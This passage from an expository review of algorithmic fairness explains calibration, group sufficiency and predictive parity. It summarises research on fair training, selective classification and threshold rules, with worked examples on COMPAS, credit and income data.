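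Strict calibration targets are especially hard to meet for small groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* applies multicalibration with an allowed error of 0.01 to groups as small as 0.1 percent of patients. Estimating a rate of 30 percent with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,100 people. A group that makes up 0.1 percent of patients would reach that size only in a dataset of 2.1 million, and each interval of scores would need 2,100 group members.

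Correcting groups separately can improve ranking as well as calibration, because it changes how members of different groups rank against each other. For example, *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* studies models that predict whether a mutation is harmful, and fits a separate curve for each type of position in a protein. The overall AUC rose for nearly all the models trained without labelled examples, sometimes with a correction fitted on as few as 250 cases, and fell for only one. Ranking within individual proteins did not get worse.

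Changing how a model is trained can shift accuracy between groups. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* compares ordinary training with a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. For Black patients, squared loss averaged over follow-up time fell from 0.367 to 0.197. It rose modestly for white and Asian patients and stayed at 0.287 overall. The ordinary model was a poor starting point, which left room for a large improvement. A model that gave every patient a 50 percent chance of survival at all times would have a loss of about 0.25.

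### Training for sufficiency

A developer can aim for sufficiency during training instead of correcting scores afterwards. Shui, Xu and colleagues (2022) designed a method for doing this with many groups and few cases in each, in *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups*. They doubted that ordinary training would produce sufficiency on such data, because a large model can fit a small group's data too closely.

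Their starting point is a bound on the sufficiency gap. Let R*, as before, be the true risk given a person's features and group. For any score R,

sufficiency gap ≤ 4·E|R − R*|.

A score close to each group's best possible predictor is therefore both accurate and nearly sufficient. With squared loss, this result implies Liu and colleagues' excess-risk bound, and their proof of that bound inspired the result.

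The factor of 4 can be reduced to 2. The gap compares two rates, each an average of R* among people with the same score. On average, each rate is therefore within E|R − R*| of the score, so the two differ by at most twice that.

The bound is useful only if the groups' best predictors are similar, as Shui and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example where no score based on X was sufficient, these predictors differ so much that no training method can bring the gap below 0.1 without more features or access to group membership.

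### The two-level method

Training a separate model on each group's few cases would fit noise. Shui and colleagues instead train one shared model together with a temporary model for each group. Each model is a probability distribution over the weights of a neural network, with a mean and a variance for every weight. Write Q for the shared distribution and Q_a for group a's. Training alternates between two levels:

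- **Lower level:** hold Q fixed and, for each group, choose the Q_a that minimizes the logistic loss on the group's data plus λ·KL(Q_a‖Q).
- **Upper level:** hold the group models fixed and choose the Q that minimizes the average of KL(Q_a‖Q) over the groups.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It keeps the model for a group with few cases close to the shared model unless the group's data strongly support a larger difference. The upper level then moves the shared model towards the group models. An exact solution would set each mean weight to the simple average across groups, so a group of 75 cases would count as much as one of 400. In practice, the method takes small steps, each using a random selection of groups.

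After training, the developer discards the group models. A new person's score is the average output of several networks drawn from Q, and computing it does not require the person's group.

Shui and colleagues also bound how much worse the models may do on new data. With |A| groups of m cases each and losses no larger than L, the average true loss of the group models is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most the sum of:

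- their average loss on the training data;
- L/√(|A|m) times the sum of √KL(Q_a‖Q) over all groups;
- L·√(log(1/δ)/(|A|m)).

The last term shrinks as groups are added, even if each group stays small. With 200 groups of 100 cases and δ = 0.05, it is 0.012·L. But the middle term equals L·√(|A|/m) times the average of √KL, which is 1.4·L times that average here. This term grows with the number of groups unless their models stay extremely close to the shared one. The guarantee applies to the temporary group models, not to the shared model that makes the final predictions. The guarantee helps to explain why the lower level includes a penalty, but it doesn't show that the final scores will be accurate.

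### Results on two text datasets

The first test was to predict whether an Amazon review gave at least four stars. It used reviews by 200 people, with 75 to 400 reviews each, and treated each reviewer as a group. The second test was to recognise toxic comments, with four groups based on race: Black, white, Asian, and Latino or other. In both tests, a language model called DistilBERT turned each text into 768 numbers, and a four-layer network used them to make the prediction. Shui and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and compared the method with ordinary training and four alternatives.

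| | Amazon reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy across methods | about 82–83% | about 91.5–92% |
| Range of sufficiency gaps across methods | about 0.20–0.26 | about 0.06–0.12 |
| Reduction in the gap with the new method | about 0.03 | 0.03–0.035 |
| Change in accuracy | slight fall from ordinary training | almost none |

The result on toxic comments is more convincing. The gap fell to a similarly low level for all four groups, while the other methods left large gaps for the Asian group and the Latino or other group. Results were similar for groups based on gender and religion.

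On the Amazon data, a gap above 0.2 is still large, but much of it could be noise. If a reviewer had 100 test reviews spread evenly over ten score intervals, chance alone would produce a measured gap of about 0.1. Differences between methods are still informative because the noise is roughly the same for all of them.

On the Amazon data, a penalty strength λ between 0.2 and 1 gave both high accuracy and a small gap. With λ near zero, the group models fitted their few cases too closely, and both measures got worse. With λ = 50, the models learned almost nothing from the data, accuracy fell to 55 percent, and the gap was again large. Across these settings, accuracy and sufficiency mostly improved or worsened together.

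The method also improved calibration, both overall and within each group, although it does not aim for this directly. Shui and colleagues say that the theoretical relation between calibration and group sufficiency was still open, as was the analysis for finite samples. By calibration they mean overall calibration, which has a simple relation to sufficiency when both conditions hold exactly. Their theory does not explain why training for approximate sufficiency on limited data should also improve calibration.

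### Letting the predictor abstain

A predictor can also leave uncertain cases to a person. Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, study predictors that make a decision only when confidence is high enough, meaning that the score is far enough from 0.5. Requiring more confidence usually raises overall accuracy, but Jones and colleagues had already shown that it can lower accuracy for one group. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria*, found the same problem when the prediction is a quantity instead of a yes or no.

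Calibration by group prevents this. If a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent risk in both groups, a "yes" at that score is right 90 percent of the time in each. Requiring more confidence for a decision then removes the least reliable decisions first. Bu and colleagues prove that neither accuracy nor positive predictive value can fall in any group as the required confidence rises. Without calibration, a score of 0.9 in one group might mean a 60 percent risk and a score of 0.7 a 75 percent risk. A stricter standard would then remove the more reliable decisions at 0.7 and keep the less reliable ones at 0.9.

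Their training method penalizes the information that group membership adds about the outcome once the model's internal features are known. To estimate this, it trains a separate predictor for each group on those features. It then compares how well each person's own group's predictor and a randomly chosen group's predictor fit that person's outcome. If the features are sufficient, the two fit equally well. Shui and colleagues' method trains one model to be close to several group models, whereas this one changes the features until the group models give the same predictions.

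The table compares ordinary training with the penalized version. Accuracy is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of cases decided, and the precision gap is the area between the two groups' curves for positive predictive value:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalized | Precision gap, ordinary | Precision gap, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.931 | 0.887 | 0.220 | 0.021 |
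| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 0.852 | 0.975 | 0.094 | 0.013 |
| Toxic comments | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.064 | 0.031 |

The precision gap shrank on all four datasets, and accuracy fell only on Adult income. Bu and colleagues had altered that dataset to create a disparity, keeping only 50 high earners of one sex. This left very few examples for learning what distinguishes high earners in that group and made sex much more informative about income. Either change could explain the loss of accuracy, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

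## Whether fairness is asked of the score or of the decision

A court or a bank has to turn scores into decisions. With enough data and permission to use group membership, it can calibrate its scores without losing accuracy. But the decisions it makes from those scores usually violate predictive parity, and correcting them reduces accuracy.

### What a threshold does to calibrated scores

Suppose two groups of 1,200 people have scores that are calibrated by group, and everyone with a score above 0.5 gets a "yes":

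| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 300 | 480 |
| People with a score of 0.6 | 300 | 0 |
| People with a score of 0.4 | 300 | 0 |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 300 | 720 |
| Base rate | 50% | 44% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 70% | 80% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | 30% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 80% |

A score of 0.8 means the same risk in both groups, but a "yes" decision means a lower average risk in group a than in group b. In group a it covers people with scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and in group b only people with 0.8.

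Making the PPV and the FOR equal across groups requires changing some of these decisions. With calibrated scores, a "yes" above 0.5 and a "no" below it is already the decision more likely to be right for each person. Any change therefore lowers expected accuracy, even though making the scores sufficient did not lower it.

A main argument for calibration was that it lets a judge ignore a defendant's group. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, point out that this stops being true once a threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. A judge who sees only a "yes" can learn more about the defendant's risk by asking which group the defendant belongs to.

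### Leaving some cases undecided

Sometimes no rule based on the scores can fix the problem. If everyone's score is their group's base rate, the PPV in each group will equal that base rate, however the rule chooses whom to flag. If the groups share the same range of scores, setting a separate threshold for each group can equalize either the PPV or the FOR, but not always both.

Separate thresholds can also work against the group that is already worse off. Suppose a bank approves applicants who are likely to repay, and one group has more people with very high scores. At a common threshold, that group's approved applicants repay more often. Equalizing the PPV then requires a lower threshold for the better-off group or a higher one for the other, which Canetti and colleagues call "blatantly unfair".

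Their alternative is to let the algorithm abstain and pass some cases to another decision-maker. Each group gets two thresholds, with a "yes" above the upper one, a "no" below the lower one and no decision in between. In the example, the algorithm could decide cases in group a only when the score is 0.8 or 0.2. Both groups would then have a PPV of 80 percent and an FOR of 20 percent, but the algorithm would abstain on 600 people, all in group a.

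Abstaining can equalize the false-positive and false-negative rates as well, if the algorithm abstains on enough people that the remaining scores have the same distribution in both groups. Here it would also have to abstain on 100 of the 300 people in group a with a score of 0.8. It would then decide 500 cases in group a, 40 percent with a score of 0.8 and 60 percent with 0.2, the same mixture as in group b. Both groups would have a false-positive rate of 14 percent and a false-negative rate of 27 percent.

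This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the base rate among people who get a decision is now 44 percent in both groups. The theorem still applies to everyone, including the people whose cases went elsewhere. The whole process cannot equalize all four measures unless the second decision-maker makes no mistakes.

Canetti and colleagues tried both methods on COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants. Using two thresholds per group, they approximately equalized the PPV and the FOR while abstaining on fewer than 20 percent of defendants. However, the rule was much stricter for Black defendants. To equalize all four measures, the algorithm had to abstain on about 36 percent of all defendants if it abstained only on Black defendants, and on about 25 percent if it abstained only on white defendants or equally often in both groups.

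Many of the abstentions needed to equalize all four measures were at the extremes of the scale, where the algorithm was most confident. The abstaining predictors of Bu and colleagues, by contrast, leave only uncertain cases to a person. Abstaining when the algorithm is confident is also harder to justify to a defendant with a very low score, who may have to stay in jail until a further hearing. Whether that delay is worth it depends on how accurate the second decision is. A further medical test may be very accurate, but a judge deciding on bail makes errors too.

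### When the highest scorers lose out

Baumann and colleagues require a decision for everyone and ask which rule is best for the decision-maker. They first consider equal PPVs as the only fairness constraint, and assume large groups whose scores cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the PPV has to equal some target t, and selecting people with that average score is profitable. The decision-maker then wants to select as many people as possible while keeping their average score at t. If t is above the group's base rate, the decision-maker drops the lowest scorers, which gives an ordinary threshold. If t is below the base rate, the average of the whole group is too high, so the decision-maker has to drop the highest scorers.

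In one of their simulations, a bank gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 from each default, so it would normally lend to anyone with at least a 30 percent chance of repaying. The larger group has a base rate of repayment of 39 percent. The other group is a tenth of its size and has a base rate of 60 percent. The most profitable rule with equal PPVs has these thresholds:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
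|---|---|---|
| Who gets a loan | chance of repaying of at least 37% | chance of repaying of at most 84% |
| PPV | 56% | 56% |

The bank refuses the safest applicants in the smaller group and lends to the riskiest. When the two groups were the same size, the best rule was less strange, with thresholds of 44 and 8 percent and a PPV of 60 percent in both groups. The bank could use those thresholds in the unequal case too, but a stricter threshold for the larger group would cost it more than turning away a few excellent customers in the smaller one.

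Predictive parity also requires equal false omission rates, which leads to a different kind of unfairness. Baumann and colleagues prove that the optimal rule can be a plain threshold in at most one group. In every other group, some people get a "no" while others with lower scores get a "yes".

They also applied their rules for equal PPVs or equal FORs to recidivism predictions from a logistic regression on the COMPAS data. With a common threshold of 0.85, the PPV was 92 percent for both white and non-white defendants. With a threshold of 0.15, it was 42 percent for white defendants and 50 percent for non-white defendants. The same scores can therefore pass or fail Northpointe's test depending on the threshold. In the second case, the best rule that equalized the PPVs detained white defendants with a risk above 27 percent and non-white defendants with a risk above 5 percent.

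### Which combinations are possible

Real scores, such as COMPAS scores, often take only a few values, so the assumption of a continuous range doesn't hold. Benger and Ligett (2026) solve the problem exactly for any finite set of calibrated scores. They plot each decision rule with its PPV, p, on the horizontal axis and its FOR, q, on the vertical axis.

First take a single group with base rate π, and suppose the rule flags a share μ of it. Since everyone is either flagged or not,

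π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

For a fixed μ, all possible rules therefore lie on a straight line through the point (π, π). The best rule on the line has the highest p and the lowest q. It flags people in order of their scores until it reaches the share μ, choosing at random among people with the last score if there are too many of them. If that last score is s, the highest possible PPV is

p = s + c/μ,

where c is the sum, over all scores above s, of the share of people with that score times its distance from s. For example, suppose we flag 40 percent of group a. That includes everyone with a score of 0.8 and 180 of the 300 people with 0.6. Then c is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and p is 0.6 + 0.05/0.4 = 0.725.

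We can make a rule worse by ignoring a person's score with some probability and flagging them with probability μ instead. The more often we do this, the further the rule's point moves along the line towards (π, π), where people who get a "yes" and people who get a "no" have the same risk. The points between the best rules and (π, π) make up the feasible region. Its outer boundary consists of curved pieces and straight edges that meet at corners, which are the plain thresholds.

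Predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR) in both groups, so the possible solutions are the points where the two groups' regions of achievable values overlap. At each PPV, the lowest FOR that both groups can reach is the higher of their two individual minimums. A point on the boundary of the overlap is therefore on the boundary of at least one group's region, but usually inside the other's. A plain threshold cannot produce a point inside a region, so at least one group usually needs a partly random rule. Sometimes a plain threshold cannot produce any point on the overlap's boundary for either group.

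### Finding the most accurate fair rule

The most accurate rule is always on the shared boundary, because for any overall share of people flagged, a higher PPV means fewer errors. The algorithm follows this boundary from left to right:

1. Start with a PPV equal to the higher of the two base rates.
2. Find which piece of each group's boundary applies at this PPV, and which group has the higher minimum FOR. That group limits what is possible.
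3. Solve a quadratic equation to find where the two curves cross and the limiting group changes. Two pieces can cross at most twice.
4. On each stretch between crossings, find the lowest loss by checking the ends and the solutions of another quadratic equation.
5. Continue to the highest PPV that both groups can reach, then check the vertical edge there if the boundary has one.

The algorithm's only inputs are the calibrated scores, the number of people in each group with each score, and the group sizes. It needs no new outcome data or retraining, and it can also minimize a loss that weights the two kinds of error differently.

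In the example, group b has only two scores, so its region is a rectangle with PPVs from 0.44 to 0.8 and FORs from 0.2 to 0.44. Group a limits the choice. The corners of the shared boundary that match group a's three possible thresholds are:

| PPV | FOR | Flagged in group a | Flagged in group b | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 25% | 10% | 63.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% | 35% | 70.0% |
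| 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 60% | 66.5% |

The middle row is the best point on the boundary. Group a keeps its original threshold, while the decisions for group b have to get worse. One way to do this is to flag 350 of the 480 people in group b with a score of 0.8, together with 70 of the 720 people with a score of 0.2. Of these 420 people, 294 (70 percent) have the outcome. The other 130 people with a score of 0.8 get a "no".

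The share of correct decisions in group b falls from 80 to 70 percent, while the decisions in group a stay the same. As with the equal-cost constraint of Pleiss and colleagues, the groups become equal because predictions for one of them get worse, but here the scores stay just as informative.

### Results on credit, recidivism and income

Benger and Ligett tested the method on three datasets. In the table, the first number in each pair is for white people or men, and the second is for Black people or women:

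| | FICO credit scores | COMPAS | California census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary threshold | 0.8819 | 0.6629 | 0.8190 |
| Accuracy, predictive parity | 0.8676 | 0.6563 | 0.8167 |
| PPV, ordinary threshold | 0.91 and 0.79 | 0.66 and 0.68 | 0.80 and 0.76 |
| PPV, predictive parity | 0.91 for both | 0.64 for both | 0.78 for both |
| FOR, ordinary threshold | 0.20 and 0.13 | 0.33 and 0.36 | 0.17 and 0.14 |
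| FOR, predictive parity | 0.23 for both | 0.33 for both | 0.15 for both |

The losses in accuracy are much smaller than in the constructed example, at 1.4 percentage points for credit, 0.7 for COMPAS and 0.2 for income. But overall accuracy doesn't show who is worse off. A "yes" for credit means that the lender expects repayment, and the PPV for Black applicants has to rise from 0.79 to 0.91. The rule for Black applicants is still a threshold, unlike the rule for white applicants, which cannot be one. That threshold must therefore be stricter, so fewer Black applicants get credit.

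On COMPAS, the best rule flags every Black defendant with a score of at least 5. This threshold is lower than the ordinary one, so it flags more Black defendants, and their PPV falls from 0.68 to 0.64. White defendants again need a rule that isn't a threshold, and the closest threshold would be a score of at least 6.

For these COMPAS figures, Benger and Ligett gave each score the rearrest rate for white and Black defendants combined, and treated the result as calibrated by group. The scores are only roughly calibrated by group, so actual decisions would have only roughly equal PPVs and FORs.

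The income experiment is a more realistic test because the researchers had to estimate the calibrated scores. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, calibrated it separately for men and women, and evaluated the decisions on new people. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average gap in PPV fell from 0.036 to 0.005, and the average gap in FOR fell from 0.033 to 0.004. They also proved that if no score is wrong by more than ε, neither gap can exceed 2ε.

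Predictive parity can also increase the difference in how often the groups get a "yes". Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, show that a rule can flag equal shares of two groups with different base rates and still have equal PPVs, but generally not if the FORs must be equal too. The equation for π gives the size of the difference. If both groups have the same p and q, then

difference in shares flagged = difference in base rates / (p − q).

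For any imperfect rule, p − q is less than 1, so the shares flagged in the two groups differ by more than their base rates do. On COMPAS, p − q is 0.31, so each percentage point of difference in base rates adds about 3.2 points to the difference in the shares labelled high-risk.

A developer who also cares about error rates can use the algorithm to find the rule closest to separation among those with predictive parity. Accuracy falls only slightly further, to 0.8659 on the credit data and 0.6526 on COMPAS. On COMPAS, the resulting PPV and FOR equal those of Black defendants under the ordinary threshold, so only the rule for white defendants changes. This seems a better choice than the most accurate rule, which gains 0.4 percentage points of accuracy by labelling more Black defendants high-risk.

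### More than two groups

Each additional group can only shrink the overlap between the regions. The shared PPV must be above every group's base rate and no higher than any group's highest score. The shared FOR must be below every group's base rate and no lower than any group's lowest score. In the example, adding a third group with a base rate of 0.85 would rule out any solution, because nobody in group a or b has a score above 0.8.

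Trivial sufficiency remains possible in some of these cases. With two groups, for instance, a rule could give a "yes" to everyone in one and a "no" to everyone in the other. This is the decision version of the base-rate score and is just as useless. Benger and Ligett suggest that with many groups it may be better to minimize the differences in PPV and FOR than to insist on removing them. Baumann and colleagues add that a smaller overlap pushes rules further from plain thresholds, so more people lose out to lower scorers in their own group.

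### Calibrated scores with equal error rates in decisions

Applying one fairness requirement to the scores and another to the decisions can also help. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar require the scores to be calibrated within each group and the decisions to have equal error rates across groups. They assume the decision-maker uses one fixed cutoff for everyone and design the scores so that this cutoff produces decisions with equal error rates.

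Calibration is a fairly weak restriction on decisions. A set of decisions can come from some calibrated score with a given cutoff if and only if, in every group, the PPV is at least the cutoff and the FOR is below it. This condition is enough because we can give everyone who gets a "yes" their group's PPV as a score, and everyone else their group's FOR. These scores are calibrated, and applying the cutoff to them gives the original decisions.

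In the example, group a has false-positive and false-negative rates of 30 percent at a cutoff of 0.5. Flagging about 426 of the 480 people at 80 percent risk and 146 of the 720 people at 20 percent risk gives group b the same rates. Its PPV is then 0.65, above the cutoff, and its FOR is 0.25, below the cutoff, as required.

The scores don't have to be as crude as those two values. To get a "yes" for the 146 low-risk people, we can mix them with an equal number of high-risk people and give them all 0.5. To get a "no" for the remaining 54 high-risk people, we can mix them with slightly more than 54 low-risk people and give them all just under 0.5. Everyone else keeps their old score:

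| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of decisions | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| False-negative rate of decisions | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Generalized false-positive rate of scores | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Generalized false-negative rate of scores | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| PPV of decisions | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| FOR of decisions | 0.30 | 0.25 |

This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which apply when a single output has to meet both conditions. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns scores, which here still have unequal generalized error rates, and Chouldechova's concerns decisions, which here still violate predictive parity. Reich and Vijaykumar prove a general version for any single output, then avoid the conflict by applying each condition to a different output.

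On COMPAS, decisions can have equal error rates for Black and white defendants while the scores stay calibrated by race. Pleiss and colleagues had found no calibrated scores for these groups with equal generalized false-positive rates, so it matters whether equality is required of the scores or of the decisions.

### What the combination costs

Equalizing error rates reduces accuracy, whatever the method. In the example, the share of correct decisions in group b falls from 80 to 70 percent. Squared loss in that group also rises, from 0.16 to about 0.19, because people with different risks now share scores.

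The lending simulation of Reich and Vijaykumar, which equalized only creditworthy applicants' chances of a loan, separates these costs. The lender's cutoff was about 0.9, and "loss" is the expected loss from both kinds of mistake:

| | Lender's loss | Creditworthy people approved, more / less education | Squared loss of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction from all features | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% | 0.072 |
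| Equal approval rates, no calibration | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | not applicable |
| Equal approval rates and calibration | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 0.073 |
| Best prediction without sensitive features | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% | 0.077 |

The lender loses 0.015 when approval rates are equalized. Also requiring calibration adds no further loss. The scores become only slightly less accurate. Removing sensitive features, a common way to pursue fairness, is worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups.

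The method isn't always possible. If the features are too uninformative, no calibrated score gives equal error rates at the decision-maker's cutoff, except by approving everyone or no one. Better data make a solution easier to find. With more than two groups, the equal error rates must be achievable in every group and satisfy the limits on positive predictive value and false omission rate for the groups with the highest and lowest base rates.

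It also depends heavily on knowing the cutoff. In the example, 291 people in group b have a score of exactly 0.5. If the decision-maker raises the cutoff to 0.55, all of them get a negative decision, and group b's false-negative rate rises from 30 to 58 percent while group a's stays at 30 percent. Reich and Vijaykumar propose a version that leaves a gap in the scores around the expected cutoff. Keeping the range from 0.45 to 0.55 empty would solve the problem here, but it would raise group b's squared loss from 0.190 to 0.195.
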